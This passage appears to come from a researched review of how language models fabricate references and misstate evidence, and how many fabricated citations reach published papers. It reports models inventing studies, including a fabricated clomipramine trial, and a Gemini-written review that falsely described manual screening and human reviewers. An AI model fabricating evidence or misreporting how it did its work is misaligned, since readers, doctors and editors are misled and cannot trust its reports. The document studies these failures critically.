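In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. On average, 29% of the models' references were invalid in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. Even for the best model overall, from DeepSeek, the rate ranged from 3% in computer vision to 53% in the miscellaneous category "other computer science".

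The real references that models produce also tend to be heavily cited. In Naser's test, the median confirmed reference had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in those fields has between 50 and 100. In the large GPT-4o study by Algaba and colleagues, about 90% of the references that existed were among the 10% most cited in their field. A list made up entirely of real references can therefore still leave out most of the relevant literature.

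New papers have had little time to become well known, and all ten models in Naser's test did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for recent work. Xu and colleagues found that the share of invalid references rose steadily with the year printed in the reference, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Part of the reason is that training stops at some date. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* gives October 2024 as GPT-5's cutoff, so without search the model could hardly name a real paper from the middle of 2025 and should name none.

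Bhattacharyya and colleagues found no such increase in fabrication for papers about "recent advances" in medicine. GPT-3.5 fabricated 34% of the references in those papers, compared with 36% for prevention and 66% for inequalities in healthcare. The prompt did not require recent references, so the model could cite older work.

Experiments also differ on which details are most often wrong. Walters and Wilder, and later Linardon and colleagues, found fewer errors in authors' names than in most numerical details. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which tested several models on 50 computer science topics, found that authors' names were the least accurate field. This difference may arise because the two earlier studies looked for errors only in references they had already traced by title and authors. They were more likely to class a reference with the wrong authors as fabricated, and they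 did not count errors in fabricated references.

### Larger models without search

Naser left out the largest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and models specialised in reasoning. Most of the ten models tested are the small, cheap versions that companies offer alongside their main products, and larger models might do better.

In one part of *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues switched off online search, which makes it the closest thing to a test of large models working from memory. The models were released in 2025, except for one from December 2024. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, at 14.7%. Among the better-known models, Claude Sonnet 4 followed at 21.4%, then GPT-5 at 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.7%. Tencent's much smaller Hunyuan-A13B reached 95.3%.

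The check behind these rates is more reliable than Naser's strict threshold. The software compared only titles and allowed a difference of one or two words in a long title. When the researchers checked 400 of the references it had marked invalid by hand, they agreed with the software on 392. However, the prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and did not allow an empty list. Asking for 30 references instead of 10 made no consistent difference, so the length of the list does not explain the high rates. But the experiment cannot show what the models would have done if allowed to give fewer.

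Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. The full GPT-5 had an invalid rate of 42.5% in their test, while the smaller GPT-5-mini had an unconfirmed rate of 11.4% in Naser's. Larger models did better than smaller ones in both of Naser's comparisons, so the gap probably comes from the tests, which is a good reason to take Xu and colleagues' caveat seriously.

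Searches of arXiv and PubMed in October 2026 found no published experiment that counts false references from the largest models of 2026 with search switched off. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) asks models to name up to 30 earlier papers from memory, but its software replaces each title with the closest search result, however poor the match, so an invented title can be replaced by a real paper before scoring.

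Recent tests of ChatGPT have found lower rates, but they do not isolate the model's memory. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) put questions based on orthopaedic guidelines to the paid version of ChatGPT. They classed 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) as fabricated, a category that included any study missing from PubMed. Just under half the references were correct in every detail, and only 28 of the 350 answers had a completely correct reference list. ChatGPT could search the web automatically, and the researchers did not record when it did.

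*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found that ChatGPT-5 fabricated no cardiology references in lists of up to ten entries. When the researchers asked for longer lists, it fabricated ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry. Nine of the ten were on one emerging topic, which also had the longest list, so the test cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of asking for more references.

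## Experiments that check the claims in generated reviews

A review can cite only real papers and still misreport them, so some researchers compare its statements with the evidence.

### Checking one statement at a time

Checkers usually first split the text into single statements. The invented sentence about naps and word recall contains four: that recall was better, that the naps caused the improvement, that they lasted about thirty minutes, and that the nappers were over seventy. A paper could support three of these but not the fourth. The checkers then look for evidence on each statement in the cited paper, a paper the user supplied, or a clinical guideline. Experts or a second language model judge whether the evidence supports the statement.

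The measured rate of unsupported claims depends heavily on whether a study counts whole replies or individual statements. If a reply contains ten statements and each has an independent 93% chance of being supported, about half of all replies will contain at least one unsupported statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) quotes both kinds of figure from a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues. Between 50% and 90% of replies from seven models were not fully supported by their sources, and about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

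Judges can disagree, so many studies have two people judge the same statements. The percentage on which they agree can look impressive when nearly all the statements are correct, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of statements the judges agree on and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance. Two judges who each call 90% of statements correct would agree on 82% of them even if they judged at random. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

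A model can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), two researchers re-checked 178 peer-review comments that GPT-5.5 had labelled for factual errors, and their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.76 and 0.77. But each comment concerned only one paper, while a sentence in a literature review may summarise several.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either, because judges can make the same mistake. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims about European heart guidelines that an automatic checker had accepted, and found five errors. All five were minor, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The error rate was 27.3% among claims on which two model judges had disagreed and 2.2% among the rest, which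 works out to three errors in 11 claims and two in 89. These counts are small, but they suggest that experts with limited time should start with the disputed claims. The experts saw only accepted claims, so we can't tell from their review how many correct ones the checker rejected.

### Invented evidence for migraine drugs

An early experiment used drugs that do not prevent migraine to see whether ChatGPT would produce evidence for them anyway. Moskatel and Zhang (2023), in *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, asked the GPT-3.5 version in April 2023 whether each of 47 drugs was effective for preventing migraine, adding "Give 3 citations if they exist."

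Five of the drugs were negative controls, which doctors do not use to prevent migraine and nobody had studied for that purpose. ChatGPT correctly reported no evidence for one of them, the diabetes drug acarbose. It claimed some evidence for methotrexate and natalizumab, which act on the immune system, and limited evidence or research for the antibiotic ceftriaxone and the stomach-acid drug famotidine. It gave three references for each of these four drugs, and none of the 12 papers was real. One was a "preliminary study" of famotidine combined with a painkiller. ChatGPT wrote that the combination significantly reduced the frequency and intensity of migraines.

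ChatGPT also invented evidence that contradicted medical advice. The American Academy of Neurology's guideline recommends against clomipramine for preventing migraine, but ChatGPT made up a 16-week, placebo-controlled trial of 39 patients in which those on clomipramine had significantly fewer migraines. Across all the drugs, 76 of 115 references (66%) were to papers that do not exist.

ChatGPT did much better on the 14 drugs with US approval or good evidence, and correctly called all of them effective. Before Moskatel and Zhang removed duplicates, 26 of the 42 references for these drugs were real, compared with 18 of 81 for the other drugs. But ChatGPT could also give a correct answer with false references, as it did for the blood-pressure drug atenolol, where it cited three papers that do not exist.

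The prompt allowed ChatGPT to give one or two references, but it gave three for 41 drugs and none for the other six. Moskatel and Zhang asked about most drugs only once. When they repeated the question for 14 drugs two weeks later, the answers were similar.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

When the user supplies a paper, the model doesn't have to recall it, but its summary can still claim more than the paper does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping a limit on who it applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

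One abstract reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide was better than placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that the abstract's conclusion did not make.

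In 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion to begin with. The table gives the percentage of summaries with one, under three different prompts:

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across the models tested, it nearly doubled the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, just as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also tried only one wording, so a more specific instruction, such as to keep the past tense and name the study population, might work better.

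They then compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper's abstract calls this "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference, because a ratio of odds is larger than the matching ratio of percentages. For example, ChatGPT-4o's 65% in the table is just over three times the 20% in the original abstracts, but the odds are more than seven times as high.

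These figures measure how a conclusion is worded, not whether it is true. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralisation, as the dulaglutide summary does, though it would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad conclusions are justified, but they judged the summaries against the original text because the user had asked for a summary of it.

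They recommend Claude for summaries because none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts. But 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries had a broad conclusion, twice as many as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). They tested the newest models in March 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

### What experts found wrong

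In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) checked summaries for errors of any kind. A professor, a recent graduate and three versions of ChatGPT (3.5, 4 and 5) each summarised the same 15 highly cited papers. Two specialists in evidence synthesis then checked whether each claim appeared in the paper, without knowing who had written the summary.

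| Summaries with | ChatGPT, assessor 1 | Human, assessor 1 | ChatGPT, assessor 2 | Human, assessor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 29 of 45 | 25 of 30 | 16 of 45 | 22 of 30 |
| One minor error | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| One major error | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Several errors | 8 | 1 | 20 | 2 |

Both assessors in Colder Carras and colleagues' study found more errors in ChatGPT's summaries, but they differed a lot on how many, and their kappa was only 0.43. The stricter assessor correctly guessed whether a person or ChatGPT had written the summary in 71 of 75 cases, so hiding the source made little difference to him. The other assessor guessed much less accurately and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. An assessor who recognises a model's style may look harder for mistakes, and assessors often can recognise it. In *The role of large language models in the writing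 of surgical reviews*, liver surgeons could tell human from AI text 79% of the time.

The people also attempted less. They seldom commented on the quality of a study or its place in the literature, while ChatGPT usually did, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. In six of its 15 summaries, ChatGPT-5 warned of "selection bias" where the correct term was publication bias. Other errors were unrelated to such comments. ChatGPT-4 said a narrative review used "a variety of experimental methods". ChatGPT-5, given a paper on diagnosing jaw disorders, summarised one on human papillomavirus.

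Checking each statement in a review cannot reveal what the review leaves out. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, reviewers graded model-written summaries of the evidence for several cancer treatments. One treatment was a drug combination for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-4 cited a trial that had tested neither that combination nor newly diagnosed patients, and another trial the models cited had enrolled patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. The most important study, which had tested the combination directly in newly diagnosed patients, was missing.

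The most detailed list of error types comes from a test in which the models could search the web. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high to update a German guideline on a rare group of lymphomas. Specialists found 36 errors in Gemini's draft and 62 in the OpenAI model's, and sorted them into six types:

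| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Overstated evidence | Results of early-phase trials become the standard of care |
| Oversimplification | A new drug combination replaces the old one outright, where the guideline committee kept both as options |
| Wrong regulatory status | Drugs approved in the US or Japan become the current standard in Germany |
| Wrong data | A draft gives the results of one real trial as those of another |
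| Citation error | A real study appears with its first and last authors swapped |
| Fabricated study | No trial with that name, identifier or group of patients exists |

The examples of oversimplification and wrong regulatory status come from Knauer and colleagues' separate list of changes that the models wrongly predicted, and matching them to these labels is an inference. The OpenAI model gave wrong data 15 times and made up 12 studies. It reported 11 of 13 trial results correctly in the first half of its draft but only 5 of 13 in the second, so a reader who checked only the opening pages would have overestimated its accuracy. Each model wrote only one draft, so the totals are weak evidence of which model is better.

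*Peer-reviewed by human experts* (Morrone, Hortobágyi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a review that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with its web research function on. The subject was cross-education, in which training one arm or leg also strengthens the other. Four experts, who knew that a model had written the text, found that this review, too, overstated the evidence by presenting little-studied or inconsistent findings as settled. It also cited a very small case series to support a statement about how to plan cross-education studies.

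The review's account of its own methods was false too. It described screening reference lists "manually" and suggested that reviewers had compared their judgements on a sample of papers, though there were no reviewers. Morrone and colleagues think the model took such sentences from an earlier review. Checking them against the cited literature would not show that they are false, because they describe how the review itself was written.

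### How often people misquote their sources

Human authors also cite papers for claims that are not in them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), the latest meta-analysis, combines 46 studies that checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. It estimates that 16.9% of citations have errors, including 8.0% with major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all. One major error was a claim that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, which cited sources that never mention the condition. A minor one was a mention of "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

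At these rates, an article that cites sources 40 times would misreport them about seven times, three of them seriously. The estimate is uncertain because individual studies varied widely. Judges agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it.

An earlier version of the analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave an error rate of 25.4%. Some studies count errors per reference, but authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, so 25 errors per 100 references is about 16 per 100 citations. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had already obtained a lower rate by changing the denominator. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the studies from 2015, the rate fell to 17.0%. They found no improvement in citations published between 1984 and 2022, so the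 lower rate does not mean that authors have become more careful.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *MyCites* refers to a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all. Another 11.1% could be read in more than one way, including as saying the opposite.

These rates exclude wrong names, years and page numbers, which researchers count separately. In the GPT-4o mental health reviews that Linardon and colleagues checked, 36% of the real references had a wrong DOI and 15% had errors in the author list. It is hard to say how much worse this is than what people do, because a search in October 2026 found no recent meta-analysis of such errors in human reference lists.

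Because people also make citation errors, an unsupported citation doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, and it is unfair to expect a model to make no errors. But the human error rate doesn't show that models are as reliable as people, because none of the experiments above measured what share of citations misrepresent their source in reviews written from memory. The human figures also come mostly from peer-reviewed articles, while the experiments tested unedited drafts. In the one study here that checked people and models for factual errors on the same papers, the people made fewer errors.

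The human error rate is no excuse for invented papers either. A doctor who doubts the figure of 42 patients can open the cited article and find that the 42 were abscesses, but can't check ChatGPT's famotidine study because it doesn't exist.

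## Audits of published papers

Two large audits published in 2026 estimate how many invented references remain in published papers after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them. Both cover PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, but one estimates a rate there about twenty times higher than the other does.

### Two ways to count

For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three of these (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. Software searched for the references' titles in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of academic work, and found 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed news articles and other non-academic documents and corrected titles that the software had misread. This left 1.54%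 unmatched, and a final search in Google Scholar found some of those.

The remainder still includes real works, because catalogues have gaps and software misreads entries. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fabricated. They assume that the ordinary failure rate has stayed where it was in the second half of 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, and treat the excess since then as fabricated. If $u_0$ is the old unmatched rate and $\epsilon_t$ is the excess at time $t$, the probability that an unmatched reference is fabricated is

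$$p_t=\frac{\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t+u_0}$$

Suppose 0.10% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 0.37% are unmatched now. The excess is 0.27 percentage points, so about 27 of every 37 unmatched references are fabricated, though these rates can't be used to identify which ones.

| Archive | Papers | References | Excess unmatched, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
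| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

From these rates, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Their data end in August, so they projected the last four months using an exponential curve. Nearly two-thirds of the August estimate (8,140 of 12,738) comes from PubMed Central, where they evidently scaled up from a sample.

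The method would fail if real references had become harder to find since 2022. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a check in which eight students searched the internet by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive. The proportion that did not exist broadly matched the formula's prediction.

Topaz, the nursing professor whose own paper had picked up a false citation, and four colleagues looked for individual false references in 2,471,758 papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. They reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software looked up the record behind each reference's identifier and compared it with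 the details in the citing paper. When the two didn't match, a series of filters removed likely false alarms, and the software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

The software checked 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. The rate for 2025 was one in 458, and by the first seven weeks of 2026 it had reached one in 277.

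### Why the two rates differ

In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 393,000 references contained 51.3 fabrications, a rate of 0.013%. Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 0.27% for the same archive, about twenty times higher, even though their figure comes from a few months earlier.

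Most of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if the model, the author or some software had attached another paper's number. ChatGPT did that when Alkaissi and McFarlane asked it for references, but authors don't usually supply these numbers to journals. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that publishers or the archive add most of the numbers automatically, and that the most blatant fakes are therefore among the excluded references.

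*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the filter slightly differently, as requiring a DOI or a PubMed number. The argument would be much the same, because an invented paper has no DOI either.

It seems plausible that the excluded references contain enough fakes to close the gap, since most invented references should fall into this group. Ten thousand papers in the audit contain about 508,000 references, and at a rate of 0.27%, about 1,370 of these would be fabricated. Topaz and colleagues found 51, which leaves about 1,320. To account for the rest, just over 1% of the roughly 115,000 excluded references would have to be fabricated. Checking a thousand or so of them by hand would do much to settle the question.

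Both methods have other limitations. Topaz and colleagues estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated. They did not estimate how many fabricated references they missed, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out. The higher rate could be somewhat too high, because a model may reword a real paper's title so heavily that the software can't match it and counts an erroneous reference as fabricated.

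The estimate could also be too low. Zhao and colleagues excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title. For PubMed Central, they also excluded any journal or other venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, which would include most invented journals. Their software counts a title as real if it begins or ends with a shorter real title of at least ten characters, so an invented paper called "Machine learning for predicting falls in care homes" could match a real one called "Machine learning". A real title with invented authors also counts as a match.

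### False alarms

Fabricated references are difficult to flag individually because nearly all references are real. At a rate of 0.27%, 27 in 10,000 references are fabricated. A checker that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the real references would flag about 26 fabricated references and 100 real ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. At the rate of 1.3 in 10,000 found in the audit by Topaz and colleagues, about one flag in 80 would be correct.

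Available reference-checking tools have false alarm rates well above 1%. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were correct and 33 had problems ranging from wrong DOIs to invented papers.

| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
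| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with other documents. Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the sound references. Many of the mistakes happened before the search, when a tool misread the reference list in a PDF.

If 91% of Topaz and colleagues' 4,046 flags were correct, about 360 were wrong, or one for every 270,000 references checked. A rate that low requires strict filters, which probably also exclude some fabricated references. The false flags matter more in the early data. If they were spread evenly over the period, they would come to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers, more than a third of the 2023 rate of about four. The true increase would then be steeper than the twelvefold rise that the press reported.

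Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about its methods. The researchers used AI to tell fabricated references from badly formatted ones and validated the approach on 500 records. She thinks confidence in the findings should depend on how they designed and tested that system.

### Conference papers checked by hand

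In smaller audits, people can check the suspicious references themselves. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers because they mentioned these conferences or arXiv and their titles were missing from bibliographic databases. The researchers then searched for the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fabrication in each paper. They confirmed a fabricated reference in each of 295 papers, only a tenth of those flagged.

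Only 5% of the papers with one candidate fabrication contained a confirmed one, compared with 61% of those with four candidates and all ten of those with nine or more.

Editors could therefore start with papers that have several flags. But checking only those would miss most papers with a fabrication, since two-thirds of them had only one or two flags.

The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, had 154 affected papers (3.7%). These are minimum figures because the software ignored references to other conferences and journals. *Testing Our Foundations* found the same pattern in computing education, on a smaller scale. Of 464 candidate references, it confirmed 30 as hallucinated, all in the most recent papers. At the field's largest conference, the number rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

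Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked the references in papers from four supercomputing conferences in 2021 and 2025. They did this without AI, using software that accepted a reference only if its title exactly matched a database record. This left five to ten references per paper to check by hand. If a web search failed, they opened the cited volume and checked the cited pages. They listed 38 cited works as missing, all in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025 and none in the 2021 papers. Some of the 38 are real works with reworded titles.

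Papers in this field often cite between 30 and 100 works, so 38 missing works in 353 papers is a rate of roughly 0.1% to 0.4%. This is much closer to the rates of Zhao and colleagues than to the 0.013% from *The Lancet*, but the papers are from a different field, so the result supports the higher estimate for PubMed Central only indirectly.

### Who cites invented work, and who gets the credit

In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one paper on urinary surgery had 18 out of 30. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. CIDRAP reported 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews usually cite more works, though, so their rate per reference may be no higher.

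Zhao and colleagues deny that a few bad papers account for the increase. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1. On SSRN, however, the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points. In 10,000 SSRN papers with 50 references each, that would mean about 740 more papers with at most five unmatched references and 200 more with at least 25. The 200 papers would contain at least 5,000 unmatched references, and the 740 at most 3,700. Papers with mostly unmatched references may have shorter lists, which would reduce their contribution, but a minority of papers could still account for much of SSRN's high rate.

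Less experienced authors cite more invented work. Before 2023, last authors on papers with fabricated references had published fewer papers than last authors on comparable papers, by 62% on arXiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025 the gap in yearly output had largely closed. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

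The names in fabricated references are often invented too. When a name matches a real researcher, that researcher averages 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers cited in comparable real references. Male names are also 6.4 percentage points more common. This fits the experiments in which models mostly recalled heavily cited papers. Some of the difference could be an artefact, because common invented names are more likely to match a real researcher's, and a profile built from a common name can combine several people's papers. Zhao and colleagues counted only papers close in subject to the citing paper, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

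### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the archive. In the manuscripts they rejected, the rate of fabricated references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, which Zhao and colleagues put at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Still, they estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references pass moderation. If both figures describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the fabricated ones. Moderation therefore does catch some of them, although moderators seldom examine reference lists and may reject a paper on its abstract alone.

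Journals removed few of the remaining fabricated references. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The sample excludes preprints that journals rejected, so the figure covers only accepted papers. Rates were lower in the highest-impact journals and higher in the lowest-impact ones, with no steady trend in between.

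Once a published paper cites an invented work, that work can enter the databases that people use to check references. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" listed in Google Scholar and cited by more than one paper. An author could copy such an entry without using a language model, and a checker that accepts any Google Scholar entry would pass it. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues required at least three citing works before they accepted an entry without an accompanying paper.

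### Language models, paper mills or indexing

Neither large audit can show what produced a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues note that the increase could also come from more activity by paper mills, which sell manuscripts to authors, or from changes in which journals the archive indexes.

They found signs of paper mills. Two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the problem is concentrated at large open-access publishers, where paper mills tend to be active. But paper mills existed long before ChatGPT, and the rate of unmatched references in all four archives was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022. Paper mills could explain the rise only if they had changed how they work, and the most obvious change is using language models, so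 the two explanations overlap.

Changes in indexing could affect either of the large audits. If an archive adds journals with weaker checks, its rate of fabricated references will rise even if no journal gets worse. If the catalogues fall behind, more real works will look invented. Neither change can explain why Bienz and colleagues found no missing works in 2021 and 38 in 2025, because they searched by hand for each work cited at the same four conferences.

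The rise in invented references began later than expected if ChatGPT's release caused it. Topaz and colleagues attribute the mid-2024 timing to publication delays of 100 to 200 days, but 200 days after the release was June 2023, a year earlier. Preprints appear on arXiv without a journal's delay, and the steepest rise there also began in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was a later generation of tools that search the web and write citations automatically. They did not test this, and authors may instead have been slow to start asking chatbots for references.

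The papers' own wording provides more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues scored 127,182 arXiv abstracts with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Subfields with higher scores had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with higher scores also tended to have more. Careless authors might be more likely both to use AI and to leave references unchecked, but even then the fabricated references could have come from the model.

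Bienz and colleagues found one real reference with a web address ending in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that strongly suggests the link came from ChatGPT. The citing paper's authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar. All four conferences required authors to declare their use of AI, and none declared using it for references.

Another of their cases shows how hard it can be to establish a source. They traced the title of one missing work to a paper on ResearchGate, a website where anyone can upload manuscripts. The paper had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and empty figures. Someone uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers.

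Language models are the most likely main cause of the increase, given the stable rates before ChatGPT, the hand checks and the link with AI-written abstracts. This evidence does not justify assuming that any particular paper was prepared using one.

### Bans, corrections and retractions

arXiv has adopted one of the strictest penalties. According to Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, it now bans authors for a year if a paper shows clear signs of unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references. The ban punishes the failure to check, so moderators need not prove exactly how a reference arose. They do have to establish that the cited work doesn't exist, and with current tools that means checking by hand.

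Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks. The organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review. Bienz and colleagues support rejection and suggest that conferences could treat false citations as misconduct. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties because authors may have copied a false reference from a contaminated database. They would give authors a checking tool before submission and encourage corrections afterwards.

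The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends submissions with suspect references back to their authors. It usually rejects a submission if the problem affects more than a small proportion of the references or undermines the whole manuscript. PLOS was considering automatic screening across all its journals. It does not automatically class a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, and it leaves the author's institution to judge that.

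Editors and researchers disagree about whether journals should retract published papers that contain invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two major medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They hope this would make authors check more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks retraction should depend on whether the reference supports the paper's results. Topaz agrees, and prefers a correction when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings.

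At the time of the audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake citations, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

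## Theory: why training produces confident false statements

Errors in the training data are at best a partial explanation for invented references, because a model can copy an invented reference only if somebody has already written it down. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if every document it learns from is true.

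Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. From many such sentences, a model can learn that "sandwich" often follows "tuna", which helps it predict text. If it uses the same probabilities to write new sentences about people's lunches, nearly all of those sentences will be false. The proof does not cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

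### Facts that occur only once

Suppose the training data is a random sample of documents, each containing one arbitrary fact. To estimate how much the sample misses, we can remove one document at random. The chance that no other document contains its fact is the share of documents whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20%, about 20% of new documents should contain a fact that the training data lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

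A model that matches the statistics of text has to produce statements it didn't see in training about as often as new documents do, which here is 20% of the time. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more of the possible ones are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

For $n$ training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

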